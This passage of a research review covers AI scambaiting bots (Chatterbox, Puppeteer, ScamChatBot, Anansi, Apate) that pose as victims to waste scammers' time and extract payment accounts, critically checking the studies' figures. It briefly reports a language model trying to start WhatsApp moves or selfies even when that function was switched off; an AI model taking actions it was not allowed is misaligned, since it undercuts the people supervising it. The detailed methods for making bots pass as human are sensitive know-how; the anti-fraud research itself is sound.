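In a technical-support scam, the victim also needs a computer, because the scammer will ask to connect to it. Almost all participants used an isolated system, usually a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. They filled it with browsing history, documents and photographs that suited the persona, such as recipes and family pictures for an elderly user. One added a fake webcam, since a laptop without a camera looks suspicious. A bot that can only talk has to make excuses at this stage, and Lenny's record with technical-support scammers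 suggests these scammers soon lose patience with a victim who won't follow instructions.

Participants also said that a convincing victim sometimes resists. One participant claims to use a small local bank with no website when a scammer demands a bank login. Another, playing an old woman, responds to aggressive scammers with "Would you talk to your mother like that?" A language model that always agrees politely would miss these opportunities to delay the scammer and sound human.

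The participants who discussed Lenny found it too predictable, and one said that scammers "catch on very quickly". They wanted new bots to draw on real scam scripts, use a range of voices, and have personas that suit the scam. Most wanted bots to collect details worth reporting as well as waste time. Most were open to using AI, which is understandable given that one participant's successful calls typically last two to three hours. Some preferred to control the call themselves.

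This advice comes from experience, and the researchers did not test whether, for example, the car horns made scammers stay longer. Many of the participants also belong to overlapping online communities, so they may agree partly because they have learned from each other.

### Chatterbox

Spokoyny and colleagues at the University of California San Diego built Chatterbox, a bot for long text conversations, and published it in October 2025. An early version held the 28-day romance-baiting conversation described earlier. Slow replies do no harm in text conversations like this, but the persona has to stay consistent for a month.

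#### Giving each persona facts and habits

Chatterbox has 37 personas, 17 men and 20 women, aged from their thirties to their seventies. The researchers first set each persona's name, date of birth and location, using common names and large American cities to avoid describing a real person. OpenAI's GPT-4o then added a height, a family, a work history, finances, hobbies and favourite films. These facts never change during a conversation.

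Fixed facts can't cover everything a scammer might say over several weeks, so the prompt also contains rules of behaviour. The persona is lonely and trusting, and gradually reveals more about itself. It writes short messages with imperfect grammar, copies the other person's style and shows renewed interest if the scammer's attention fades. It also refuses to answer trivia questions, presumably because knowing every answer would make it sound like a language model.

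The choice of model made a large difference. In early tests, OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama 3 often refused to reveal even invented personal details and wrote long, unnatural replies, and some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 for the first half of the deployment and Kimi K2 for the second. They also forced each reply into a fixed format, because the models sometimes wrote both sides of the conversation or added a comment about whether the message was appropriate.

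#### Keeping track of time and place

Early versions wished scammers good morning in the evening, discussed weekend plans in the middle of the week and ignored gaps of several days. The researchers fixed this by attaching the persona's local time to every message. They also gave the personas mealtimes and working hours, and told them to apologise for a late reply only if it came more than eight hours later or on a different day.

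Each message also includes a label naming the platform. Chatterbox meets scammers on Truth Social and Bluesky but can send pictures only on WhatsApp, and without the label the model tried to send selfies where it couldn't. The label lets it make an excuse instead, such as saying that an upload keeps failing.

#### Photographs

Scammers send photographs and voice notes and expect the victim to react. Chatterbox uses other models to transcribe the audio and caption the pictures, then adds this text to the conversation. It captions only the first frame of a video.

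The personas also need photographs. The researchers took casual selfies of real people, covered the faces and used an image model to paint in invented ones, which kept the ordinary lighting and untidy backgrounds. A second model then produced more pictures of the same invented person with other poses and expressions, for a total of four per persona. Someone checked each picture for visible errors and any likeness to a real person, and the researchers compressed the files to look like phone photographs.

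#### Moving to WhatsApp

The personas share eight WhatsApp accounts, assigned by first name, so every persona called Alex uses the same one. If a scammer wrote to that account first, the system would have no way to identify which Alex the message was for. The bot therefore never gives out its own number. It asks for the scammer's number and sends the first WhatsApp message, with an introduction such as "hey, this is Alex from Truth Social". If the same scammer is already talking to another Alex, the system stops the conversation before it moves to WhatsApp.

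When a scammer suggests a different app, the persona insists on WhatsApp and makes an excuse, such as a forgotten password or a phone with no storage left.

#### Human checks

A person decides which incoming messages to answer and chooses a standard greeting. The early exchanges also need human approval. After that, the bot can reply by itself, but a reviewer has to check the conversation after every 10 messages from the scammer. The reviewer can edit a reply, choose another or write a new one.

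A person must always separately approve moving to WhatsApp or sending a selfie. Simple text rules detect phone numbers and requests for pictures, and pause the conversation until the person approves. The researchers considered letting the language model start these actions itself, but it was unreliable and sometimes tried to start them even when the function was switched off.

### What happened when scammers met Chatterbox

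The researchers ran the system for seven weeks, from 7 July to 25 August 2025. The table's conversation figures cover only conversations with at least ten turns.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Scammer accounts that made contact | 4,725 |
| Scammer accounts that Chatterbox engaged | 568 |
| Average conversation | 44.3 messages over 7.8 days |
| Longest conversation | 487 messages over 46.3 days |
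| Conversations in which the scammer asked to change platform | 63.4% |
| Conversations in which the scammer asked for a selfie | 20.1% |
| Cost of the language model at peak use | About $2 a day |

Real scammers put effort into these conversations. They sent 21,096 messages, about twice the 10,480 they received. Many stayed even though most conversations included some test of whether the persona was real. Only a minority of the scammers revealed payment details.

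The averages describe conversations that had already got going, because reviewers chose which scammers to answer and the researchers left out the shortest exchanges. A few very long conversations also raise the average. The typical conversation was closer to 26 messages, a length that just over half reached.

Scammers usually wanted to change platform early, although the paper gives the median point as 11 messages in one place and 24 in another. Only about a third of the conversations moved to WhatsApp, partly because some personas had no account there at first. Those that moved were much longer. For conversations that began on Bluesky, the median was 55 messages if they moved and 19 if they stayed. For Truth Social, the medians were 73 and 21. The move may have prolonged the conversations, but persistent scammers are also more likely to reach that stage.

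Chatterbox met 83.7% of the requests for selfies on WhatsApp. But nearly half of all requests came on the other two platforms, so it sent a selfie in only 9.4% of conversations, less than half of those in which the scammer had asked for one. It also can't speak or appear on video, so it can't satisfy a scammer who insists on a call.

The $2 a day covers only the language model, not the phones, the SIM cards or the reviewers, who probably cost far more. The price was low partly because the provider charges less for text it has recently processed, such as a persona's long list of facts. Without that discount, the peak rate of use would have cost about $15 a day.

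The deployment shows that a language model with human supervision can hold a scammer's attention for days. The researchers did not compare Chatterbox with a simpler bot or with human scambaiters, so their results don't show how much the selfies, the local time or the detailed personas contributed.

### Testing bots on simulated scammers

Such comparisons are slow and difficult with real scammers. *Bot Wars Evolved* (Basta, Atkins and Kaafar, 2025) instead used language models to play both sides. The scammer model tried to extract personal information, while the victim model tried to keep the conversation going and reveal as little as possible. Each reply could have up to 30 words and each conversation up to 50 turns.

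GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mixtral and DeepSeek played the victim. Only Mixtral and DeepSeek played the scammer, because the researchers excluded the two OpenAI models from that role for ethical reasons. Each of the eight pairings produced 100 conversations for each of four scams (technical support, refunds, rewards and Social Security numbers), 3,200 in total. The researchers compared these with transcripts of 179 hours of human scambaiting from YouTube.

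GPT-4 then rated the replies from 1 to 3 for coherence, naturalness and how engaging they were. It gave the GPT-4 victims an average of 2.99 for naturalness. This is weak evidence, since GPT-4 was judging its own writing and every victim model scored at least 2.84. The simulated scammers scored only 1.23 to 2.29, so even by this measure the victims were talking to unconvincing scammers.

Basta and colleagues are also inconsistent about conversation length. In their summary they say DeepSeek sustained conversations best, but in their results they say GPT-4 did. The follow-up paper, *Game of Phones*, estimates from the same data that conversations averaged 35 turns with GPT-4 as the victim and 23 with DeepSeek. The detailed figures on personas and disclosed information seem to come from far fewer than 100 conversations. For some pairings, nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixth,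 which suggests only six conversations.

#### A scammer with a scoring rule

In *Game of Phones*, Basta and colleagues let the models learn from experience. Before each turn, both sides chose one of ten tactics, after seeing how well earlier choices had scored in the current game and the 20 most recent ones. The victim could delay, claim technical difficulties or ask a question, for example, and the scammer could press for urgency, offer reassurance or hang up. The scammer's score for turn t was

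U = 1 / (1 − F) + 5 · (1 − e^(−0.15r)) − 5 · t / 50 + W

where F is the share of the victim's payment card details that the scammer has obtained, and r is the number of other personal details. W is a bonus of 15 for hanging up early or 100 for getting the complete card, and is otherwise zero. The first term also stops at 100 once the card is complete. The victim's score is the scammer's with the sign reversed. At turn 25, a scammer with half the card details and nothing else scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so continuing starts to look like a poor use of time.

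Across 100 games per model, DeepSeek's conversations averaged 42 turns, up from 23 in the earlier study, while GPT-4's stayed at 35. DeepSeek's victim kept the conversation going by replying with a question in 70% of its turns. The simulated scammer tolerated this, but a real one might become suspicious of a victim who asks so many questions and gives so few answers.

The researchers report that the simulated scammers mostly hung up when the formula made staying unprofitable, which they treat as partial support for the formula. But these scammers chose their tactics by its scores, so the result reveals little about real scammers. The win rates are also hard to reconcile with the reported hang-up rate. The scammer won 49 of the 100 GPT-4 games but obtained the complete card in only 11. Under the rules, the other 38 wins should be hang-ups, which would be about 1.1% of all turns, but the paper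 reports a rate below 0.1%.

#### What a simulated scammer cannot show

A simulated scammer can't show whether a real one would believe the bot. Basta and colleagues explicitly leave the scammer's uncertainty about the victim out of their model, so their results concern a scammer who is already talking and has not become suspicious. They acknowledge that tests with human scammers would be more realistic.

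Siadati and colleagues examined a bot that wrote to 2,638 email addresses used by real scammers, and only 48.7% of the addresses replied to the first message. About half of those that didn't reply were no longer active. A simulation skips this stage because it begins with both sides already in conversation.

Real scammers also have other people to call, so whether they stay with a difficult victim depends on how promising the next one looks. The simulated scammers had only one victim at a time. Real scammers can learn about baiting from colleagues and from scambaiters' videos. The simulated conversations were also text-only, so they couldn't show whether a synthetic voice or a six-second pause would give the bot away.

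Simulations are still an easy way to find obvious faults before a bot talks to a real scammer. In *Bot Wars Evolved*, Mixtral blanked out personal details and left steps of its reasoning in its replies. Either mistake could have exposed it as a bot in its first live conversation.

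## Getting payment details out of scammers

To collect payment details, a bot plays a victim who is willing to pay but can't manage it. When the scammer names a payment method, the bot asks for the exact account number, wallet address or username. It then claims the payment failed and asks for another way to pay. A scammer who expects to be paid soon has a reason to offer a second account, and perhaps a third. The bot records each account, along with any links and phone numbers.

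### Letting the payment fail

Chatterbox, the bot that talked to scammers on social media and WhatsApp, has written instructions for getting payment details. Its persona is eager to make money but new to digital payments, and wants to start with a small amount. If a payment supposedly fails, the persona makes the same kind of excuse as when it avoids changing app. It refuses to buy gift cards because bank and cryptocurrency transfers are easier to trace. Spokoyny and colleagues collect contact details in a similar way. Their persona insists on WhatsApp only after the scammer has listed other apps and given a username or number for at least one.

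*ScamChatBot* (Acharya, Sautter and colleagues, 2024) describes a bot that relies heavily on failed payments. It poses as someone locked out of a cryptocurrency wallet or social media account, and talks to scammers who offer to recover the account for a fee. In one published conversation, the scammer asked for $100 in bitcoin. The bot said it preferred PayPal, and the scammer agreed to that too. After getting the first set of payment details, the bot normally reports a technical problem and asks for another, repeating this until the scammer has no more accounts to offer.

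These excuses use up the scammer's patience. Scammers often wanted a screenshot of the payment, which the bot couldn't produce, and 85 of the 450 who talked to it left because it had no proof of payment. Nearly half expressed resentment before they left, and some made threats. This matters less if the bot has already obtained the payment details. The researchers read 45 of the conversations closely and found three in which the scammer suspected a bot or a time-waster. All three still disclosed payment details.

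### Why the details come late

Few of Chatterbox's conversations got as far as a payment. The table covers conversations with at least ten turns.

| What the scammer revealed | All conversations | Conversations that moved to WhatsApp | Median message at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 9.4% | 21.5% | 24 |
| Email address | 4.4% | 8.6% | 60.5 |
| Image with scam or payment details | 4.1% | 11.6% | 70 |
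| Cash App account | 3.7% | 7.7% | 70 |
| Cryptocurrency address | 2.9% | 7.7% | 74 |
| Phone number not used to change platform | 2.2% | 7.3% | Not given |
| Any of these | 16.9% | 36.9% | |

The 16.9% figure overstates how often scammers disclosed payment details, because many of the links led to fake trading sites or social media accounts. At most 6.6% of conversations produced a cryptocurrency address or a Cash App account, the two clearest payment details in the table. These typically appeared after 70 or more messages, but the median conversation had about 26, so most conversations ended well before that point. The figures also imply that only about 7% of the conversations that never moved to WhatsApp produced anything on the list.

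Scammers hold back payment details partly because they want to be sure of the victim first, but the person typing may also not have an account number to give. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, describes a call-centre worker who persuaded a British man to invest £7,000 and only then messaged her finance department: "I need UK details for 7k please." Within minutes she had an invoice for payment to a Bulgarian company's account at the digital bank Revolut. Even a convincing bot would not have got an account number from her on the first day.

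*Anansi* (Pitumpe and Rahmati, 2026) found a similar division of labour in fake job offers. A recruiter makes contact, a "trainer" explains the work, and "customer support" on the fake employer's website gives out the wallet address, so a bot has to deal with all three to get it.

Other scams reach the payment stage much faster. In the account-recovery scams that Acharya and colleagues studied, scammers gave their payment details after a median of one message by email, seven on X and ten on Instagram. These scammers sell a quick service, so they have no reason to spend weeks befriending the victim.

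### Keeping the bot on task

A language model trying to get a particular detail from a scammer can drift into small talk without asking for it, or ask so often that it gives itself away. *Puppeteer* (Charnsethikul, Crotty and colleagues, 2025) adds a controller that decides at each turn whether the bot should ask or chat.

The controller keeps a separate record for each detail it wants, such as an address or a phone number. The record shows whether the scammer has given all of it, part of it or none. When the scammer gives nothing, the controller estimates which of five kinds of resistance it is facing: a request for the victim's own details, an offer of help, a claim that something has gone wrong, a refusal, or general talk. ChatGPT reads the latest message and gives each kind a probability, and the controller updates its estimates:

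new P_s = [(1 − m) · P_s + m · I_s] / Z

P_s is the current estimate for resistance of kind s, I_s is ChatGPT's probability for that kind, and m is the highest of ChatGPT's probabilities. Z scales the new estimates so that they add up to 1. If ChatGPT strongly favours one kind, m is close to 1 and the new estimates depend mostly on the latest message.

Suppose the bot asks for a phone number and the scammer answers, "Why don't you give me your number and then I'll call you?" ChatGPT gives a probability of 0.88 that this is a request for the victim's details, and the controller's previous estimate was 0.19. The numerator of the new estimate is 0.12 × 0.19 + 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.80, and scaling gives 0.67. The controller then chooses an instruction that suits a request, such as suggesting an alternative, and ChatGPT writes the reply.

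Fixed rules control how often the bot asks for details. It keeps asking while it is making progress. Otherwise, it can ask in at most two turns in a row before it has to chat for one. After 12 turns without progress, it offers one of its own invented details to try to get something back. If that fails, it stops asking and just wastes the scammer's time.

Charnsethikul and colleagues tested the bot on paid volunteers who played scammers. Half claimed to be from Amazon and half from an invented gift card company. In each scenario, 22 people talked to Puppeteer and another 22 to GPT-3.5 with a fixed prompt. The table combines the two scenarios.

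| Result | Puppeteer | GPT-3.5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained at least part of an address | 30 of 44 | 20 of 44 |
| Obtained a complete address | 15 of 44 | 15 of 44 |
| Obtained a phone number | 19 of 44 | 18 of 44 |
| Convinced the volunteer it was human | 30 of 44 | 20 of 44 |

The paper's headline figure of 68% is in the first row. Siadati and colleagues cite the comparison as 68% against 50%, but the 50% was Puppeteer's own score for phone numbers in the gift card scenario. GPT-3.5 alone scored 55% for addresses in the Amazon scenario and 36% in the gift card scenario.

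The controller's advantage in obtaining details was almost entirely in partial addresses, such as a city and state. Both versions obtained the same number of complete addresses, and Puppeteer obtained only one more phone number. Partial details would be little help with bank accounts, because an account can't be blocked without its full number. The controller seemed to make the bot more believable, but the researchers tested only 44 conversations with each version and ran no statistical tests. The volunteers had no money at stake and were told to give only the details in their assigned profiles, yet some made up false ones, and real scammers have far more reason to do so.

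### Five months of email with real scammers

Siadati and colleagues published a much larger test in September 2025, in which a bot asked real scammers for real payment accounts. The operator collected scammers' email addresses from decoy mailboxes and other scambaiting platforms, and the bot wrote to them first, using ten invented identities. A model based on ChatGPT drafted each reply from a single prompt, and a person approved it before it went out.

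Over 154 days the bot opened 2,638 conversations, which produced 18,797 messages. The scammers wrote most of the text, averaging 632 characters a message to the bot's 152. The 466 conversations that led to a disclosure took a median of eight turns and 3.3 days, and the slowest took more than 120 days.

#### What the study measured

The study's main measures are simple ratios and averages:

- disclosure rate = 100 × conversations in which the scammer gave payment details / conversations counted
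- take-off ratio = 100 × conversations the scammer answered / conversations opened
- disclosure speed = (1 / D) · Σ n_i, where D is the number of conversations with a disclosure and n_i is the number of turns that conversation i took to reach it
- human acceptance rate = 100 × drafts sent without changes / drafts reviewed

Disclosure speed is measured only in conversations where the scammer gave payment details. A bot that stopped replying to every scammer who hadn't given them within a week would appear faster but obtain fewer accounts, so the speed is informative only alongside the disclosure rate.

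The researchers also measured how much the reviewers changed each draft, by counting the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn it into the final message. They measured freshness too, which is the share of word sequences in a message that the same side had not used before. For four-word sequences, freshness averaged 0.54 for the scammers and 0.42 for the bot. The bot kept using phrases like "could you please provide the bank account details", and such repetition makes a bot easier to recognise.

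#### How many scammers gave an account

The study's headline disclosure rate of about 32% excludes scammers who never answered. The rate across all 2,638 conversations was 17.66%.

The headline result also doesn't fit the paper's other figures. If 48.7% of scammers answered and 31.74% of those disclosed an account, the rate over all conversations should be 15.5%. The paper counts 1,285 answered conversations, and 466 disclosures out of 1,285 is 36%. The researchers seem to have divided by 1,468 instead, the number left after subtracting the 1,170 scammers who, according to another passage, never replied. Elsewhere they report 509 successes among 1,599 conversations, and only 33 in one analysis.

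The 17.66% success rate is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on which conversations count as answered. It would rise only to 19% if the true number of successes were 509. It is also more useful for planning, since anyone who runs such a bot has to start with addresses that may no longer work. But it doesn't show how many different accounts the bot found, because several scammers can use the same account.

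Siadati works for CYBERA, a company that sells details of mule accounts to banks. The paper attributes the system to an unnamed enterprise, whose administrators supplied the data under a confidentiality agreement. In a press release about the research, CYBERA calls the system "our LLM-based scambaiting system" and reports the 32% figure without mentioning the scammers who never answered. The company has a commercial interest in the results and outsiders can't check the data, though neither fact makes the results wrong.

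#### Whether human editing helped

The system sent the model's drafts unchanged for 120 days, and reviewers could edit them for another 34 days. The researchers call the unedited mode "LLM-only", but a person still had to check every message for safety, so the study never tested a bot working alone.

| Measure | Unedited, 120 days | Edited, 34 days |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations opened | 1,865 | 773 |
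| Conversations answered | 891 | 394 |
| Disclosure rate, all conversations | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| Disclosure rate, answered conversations, as published | 30.9% | 34.0% |
| The same rate, recalculated from the answered conversations above | 37.3% | 34.0% |
| Mean turns to disclosure | 10.8 | 9.1 |
| Mean days to disclosure | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| Days until 90% of disclosures had arrived | 25.3 | 7.5 |

Editing made almost no difference to the disclosure rate across all conversations. The researchers report a small benefit among answered conversations, but it comes from the inconsistent count of answers. The unedited mode does slightly better when the rate is calculated from the paper's own table of answered conversations.

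The typical disclosure was hardly any faster in the edited mode, where the median time was 3.2 days, compared with 3.3 days for both modes together. The mean fell much further, from 8.9 to 3.8 days, mostly because of differences in the slowest conversations. Some of that fall may be due to the short recording period, because a disclosure that takes 60 days can't appear in a 34-day record unless the researchers followed those conversations afterwards.

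The number of days also fell much more than the number of turns (57% compared with 16%), so most of the time saved was in the gaps between messages. The operators may have just sent replies sooner, which wouldn't require any editing.

The modes also ran at different times, the operators kept changing the prompts, and nobody assigned scammers to a mode at random, so the edited mode may have had better prompts or easier scammers. A fair test would run the modes during the same weeks and assign each new scammer to one of them at random.

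The acceptance rate is no better a guide to the model's quality. The paper reports that reviewers sent 69% of drafts unchanged, but it also gives rates of 51.5% for successful conversations and 33.2% for unsuccessful ones. No weighted average of those two rates can reach 69%.

#### Whether persistence pays

Successful conversations averaged 23.4 messages, and unsuccessful ones averaged 6.9. The researchers conclude that keeping scammers engaged leads to disclosures, but the causation could partly run the other way. A scammer who intends to take a payment stays longer, and conversations often continued after the disclosure, which came after 10.3 turns on average.

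The scammers' reply times may be more useful to an operator. Scammers in successful conversations took a median of 2.4 hours to reply, compared with 6.9 hours in unsuccessful ones, so staff could prioritise scammers who reply quickly. The researchers also suggest closing a conversation after 28 days of silence, since only about 5% of scammers returned after a longer gap.

### Fake account recovery

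Acharya and colleagues attracted scammers by posing on X as people who couldn't get into a cryptocurrency wallet or a social media account. Between November 2023 and February 2024, their six accounts posted 19,001 messages, such as "I lost my facebook account password. Facebook help me now!" They received replies from 11,769 accounts that the researchers judged likely to be scammers. The wallet posts got replies more often (48%) than the social media posts (11%).

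The system then removed verified accounts, official support services and people who were only offering sympathy or advice. The bot wrote to 1,087 of the remaining contacts, and 450 replied. The reply rate was 90% on Instagram, 54% on X and 24% by email. Nearly a third of the first email replies arrived within a second, so a program must have sent them.

Of the 450 scammers who replied, 117 gave the bot a way to pay in cryptocurrency and 16 gave a PayPal account. Some may have given both, so between 26% and 30% of those who replied disclosed payment details, or 11% to 12% of all those the bot contacted.

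### Fake jobs

Pitumpe and Rahmati studied scammers who send texts offering $250 to $500 a day for simple remote work. The victim rates products on a fake website and watches earnings build up on the screen. To withdraw them, the victim must first deposit cryptocurrency. The scammer may return early deposits with a profit, and asks for larger ones until the victim has paid a large sum.

Between April 2025 and January 2026, a system called Anansi collected scammers' phone numbers from public reporting sites and volunteers, and texted them. A language model replied as an applicant with a consistent invented identity. When a scammer sent a link and a referral code, an automated browser registered on the fake site, took screenshots and completed the tasks. Anansi then asked the site's customer support where to send the deposit.

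People still had to enter each site's address and referral code, start the conversation with customer support, and step in when the model's replies sounded artificial. WhatsApp's rules for business accounts stopped the bot from writing first to a trainer, so it had to tell the recruiter that its account was restricted and ask for the trainer to write first or use Telegram.

Anansi tried to message 7,028 numbers, but 1,944 messages weren't delivered, often because the phone was off or the number was a landline. Another 1,901 got a reply. From 521 conversations, the researchers collected 471 wallet addresses, 354 of them distinct. They don't report how many scammers gave at least one address, so the table can only show an upper limit.

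| System | Scammers contacted | Replied | Gave payment details | Share of those who replied | Share of those contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siadati and colleagues' email bot | 2,638 | 1,285 or 1,468 | 466 | 32% or 36% | 18% |
| ScamChatBot | 1,087 | 450 | 117 to 133 | 26% to 30% | 11% to 12% |
| Anansi | 7,028 | 1,901 | At most 471 | At most 25% | At most 7% |

The table doesn't show which bot is best at persuading scammers, because each faced a different kind of scam and the quality of the contact list makes a large difference. Anansi relied on numbers reported by the public, sometimes long after the scammer had stopped using them. ScamChatBot wrote to people who had offered their services to one of its accounts.

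### What happens to a reported account

When a scammer sends a bot an account number, somebody has to check that the account exists and keep the conversation as evidence, because the number alone isn't proof. Three of the 51 cryptocurrency addresses that Acharya and colleagues collected were invalid. A scammer who suspects a bot could also send a stranger's account number, which would harm the stranger if a bank acted on it. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company that sells CYBERA's data, promises that CYBERA verifies every account, but doesn't explain how.

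The operator then has to get the details to a bank. The enterprise in Siadati and colleagues' study shared them through channels such as FS-ISAC, an organisation where financial companies exchange information about threats. According to Recorded Future, a bank can search for the reported accounts among its own and check outgoing payments before they reach a reported account at another bank.

A bank that finds a match among its own accounts can restrict the account, investigate the holder and file a suspicious activity report, according to CYBERA. Restricting the account protects everyone who might have paid into it, as the FBI's example of the frozen account and the $6 million payment showed. When a bank only screens outgoing payments, it protects just its own customers, because the receiving account stays open.

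#### Accounts closed and losses prevented

Acharya and colleagues provide the only count of blocked payment accounts in any of these studies. They sent PayPal 743 email addresses that scammers had used, and PayPal found accounts for 163 of them. It linked 41% of those accounts to fraud or other risks and blocked 33. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers' report caused the blocks or how much money the blocks stopped. Most of the 743 were ordinary contact addresses, not payment details that the bot had obtained.

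The researchers got a larger response from X, where one of them worked. X confirmed abuse by more than 80% of the 11,769 accounts they reported, and acted against over 3 million others linked to those accounts. But X's own rules had also detected that 80%, and the accounts were social media profiles, which are much easier to replace than bank accounts.

Both teams measured how much cryptocurrency the scammers' addresses had already received. The addresses in the ScamChatBot study had received $23.7 million, but a single address accounted for 96% of that, and the researchers caution that some of the payments may not have come from scams. The median was about $1,800. Pitumpe and Rahmati estimate that victims sent $12.3 million to their 354 wallets, after removing transfers between the wallets and likely refunds. These totals give some idea of the scale of the scams, but they don't measure losses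 prevented, and neither team reports that anyone froze a wallet.

Recorded Future claims that large banks have used CYBERA's data to prevent "multiple six-figure losses", but it doesn't name the banks or give the number of accounts, the period or the method of counting. Siadati and colleagues report no outcomes for the accounts they shared. None of these studies or companies gives the number of bank accounts closed because of a bot's reports or the total money saved.

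#### How quickly scammers replace an account

Counting even a confirmed account closure as a success would overstate the benefit if the scammer had another account ready. According to VPNCentral's *Telegram channels are turning verified bank and fintech accounts into money mule*, some sellers of mule accounts offer a replacement if a bank freezes one. The call centre that OCCRP investigated could supply an account in minutes. Closing an account still costs the scammers whatever they paid for it and any money left in it.

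Scammers may also move to banks with weaker checks. Recorded Future's *The Money Mule Solution* reports that 51% of identified mule accounts in Europe were at digital banks and financial technology companies, while 69% of those elsewhere were at major banks. The company believes criminals choose banks partly by how well the banks detect mules. If so, closing an account at one bank may send the next payment to another.

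Cryptocurrency addresses are even easier to replace, since anyone can create a new one for free. One scammer gave Pitumpe and Rahmati a different address each time they asked, explaining that each was valid for only 30 minutes. But many wallets lasted much longer. The median Ethereum wallet in their data had 34 transactions, and the busiest appeared in nine conversations and received about $2.1 million in 5,090 transactions. Reporting a wallet like that could still protect later victims.

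The value of reporting a scammer's account to the bank depends on how quickly the bank acts and how long the account would otherwise have stayed in use. Scammers often obtain an account only after a victim agrees to pay, so a bot probably learns of it while it is still active. Siadati and colleagues measured how long scammers took to disclose an account, but not how long the banks then took to act.

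## What phone companies and banks have deployed

The research bots had to find scammers, and many of the addresses and numbers they tried no longer worked. A phone company doesn't have this problem, because scammers constantly call its customers. TPG Telecom, an Australian operator whose brands include Vodafone, has diverted some of these calls to baiting bots since April 2025. The bots belong to Apate, a Sydney company that also supplies Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank.

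### A diverted call at TPG

Niesche (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a call in which one of Apate's bots plays a confused customer and stays on the line with a scammer for seven and a half minutes. The scammer claims to work for Amazon's fraud department, says that Amazon has charged the customer $999.98 for a MacBook Pro, goes through the details of the purchase, and asks for credit card details to cancel it.

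*Apate.ai use case* (2025), a case study from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, describes how TPG's network flags a call as high-risk and reroutes it to a bot before it reaches the customer. If the caller turns out to be legitimate, TPG restores the call in under 20 seconds. The system that receives rerouted calls can run in the cloud or on the operator's own premises, according to Macquarie University's *Pitting AI Against Phone Scams*.

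Software then analyses the conversation and records the organisation the scammer claimed to represent, the script, any bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets, and the times of day when scammers are most active. TPG uses the results to improve the rules that flag calls, and Apate passes intelligence to banks and other clients.

The Amazon call would give them the brand, the story and perhaps the caller's number. It probably wouldn't give them a mule account, because that scammer wanted card details and had no reason to name one. A scammer who wants a bank transfer will have to name an account if the call lasts long enough.

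TPG began the project to waste scammers' time. Amelia Limbrick, who manages fraud prevention there, told Niesche that the intelligence gathered about scams turned out to be a second benefit. TPG already learned a lot about scam texts because customers forward them, but victims of phone scams often remember only part of the conversation, and some are too embarrassed to repeat it. A bot keeps a full record, though only of calls that a filter has already recognised as suspicious.

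### Half a minute a call

The GSMA case study reports that TPG's pilot diverted more than 280,000 calls and wasted more than 100 days of scammers' time. That works out at about 31 seconds a call, though the longest lasted 54 minutes. According to Niesche, the totals had risen to 435,000 calls and seven months of scammers' time by December 2025, which works out at about 42 seconds a call.

An average that short usually combines two very different groups of calls. If nine calls in ten ended after 10 seconds, the remaining tenth would have to last about 3 minutes 40 seconds to bring the average up to 31 seconds. The short calls may come from automatic diallers that never connect an employee, which also ended many of the calls to Lenny. Some may come from scammers who recognise the bot, or from legitimate callers who are being returned to the customer. TPG could show whether the calls fall into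 two groups by publishing the median length and the share of calls longer than a minute.

The case study also claims that the pilot prevented more than $7.6 million in scam losses. The estimate is based on a method from Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, but the case study doesn't show the calculation. The figure comes to about $27 per diverted call, or nearly $3,200 per hour of scammers' time. It probably assumes that a certain share of the calls would have reached customers and cost them money.

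Even if that assumption is right, not all the credit belongs to the bots, because TPG could have protected the same customers by blocking the calls, as it does with most scam calls. The Mavenir blocking system it was using before the bots were introduced stopped almost 19 million calls in the first half of 2024, according to TelecomTV's *Australia’s TPG Telecom taps Mavenir to boost voice security for mobile users*. A blocked scammer can dial the next number at once, so the benefit of adding a bot is the time the scammer loses and any useful information they reveal, neither of which is measured by the $7.6 million.

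Diversion might also let an operator intercept calls it is not sure enough about to block, since a legitimate caller can still get through after a short delay. The case study gives no sign that TPG lowered its threshold for this reason.

The case study also reports "98% scam traffic detection accuracy" but doesn't define accuracy. If it means that 98% of the diverted calls were scams, about 5,600 legitimate callers reached a bot. The case study reports more than 20,000 impersonated organisations, or one for every 14 calls. That seems too many to be different organisations, especially as scammers tend to reuse the names of well-known banks and shops, so TPG may have counted repeated mentions of the same ones.

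#### How much of the traffic goes to bots

TPG still blocks far more calls than it diverts. Niesche reports that it blocked 37 million calls in 2025 up to mid-December, or about 106,000 a day. The diverted calls averaged about 1,700 a day.

The rate seems to have fallen since then, so steady growth is not a safe assumption. *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* (Lacsina, October 2026) gave Apate's total as nearly 590,000 diverted calls, only 155,000 more than in December, or about 500 a day. TPG may have chosen to block more of the calls, scammers may have called its customers less, or Apate's total may have been several months old.

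The bots handle an even smaller share of scam calls nationally. Australian phone companies blocked more than 109.3 million scam calls between January and March 2026, according to the communications regulator ACMA (2026). If TPG diverted 500 calls a day, it would divert about 45,000 in a quarter, or one for every 2,400 the industry blocks.

### Decoy numbers

Apate also runs decoy phone numbers. Its founder, Dali Kaafar, describes a large and growing network of them in Commonwealth Bank's June 2025 announcement (CommBank, 2025). Phone companies connect the numbers to their networks, and Apate tries to get scammers to find them. Anyone who calls or texts one reaches a bot.

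Decoy numbers largely avoid false positives and don't need a detector to decide which calls to intercept. But they receive calls only from scammers who have found them, so those calls can misrepresent the scams that customers face. A scammer who buys lists of phone numbers and calls everyone on them is likely to reach a decoy, while one who targets a single bank's customers after a data breach may never reach one.

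Diverted calls are closer to what customers would have received, but they leave out every scam that the filter missed, which are the ones an operator most needs to learn about. A company that uses both methods can fill some of the gaps if it keeps the results separate. CommBank's announcement describes only decoy numbers in detail but refers to "hundreds of thousands of scam calls diverted to bots", so a reader can't tell how many came from each source.

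Apate's text bots also seek out scammers. They follow phishing links and join online groups where scammers promote fake schemes, according to Lacsina. Ziniu News (2026) reports in *澳洲公司派AI“卧底”主动被骗* that a client can ask for specific information, such as the bank account behind a particular scam. The research bots that wrote to scammers by email and text worked in a similar way. This approach should produce more payment details per conversation than diverted calls do, but Apate hasn't published a disclosure rate for either.

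### From a family picnic to a company

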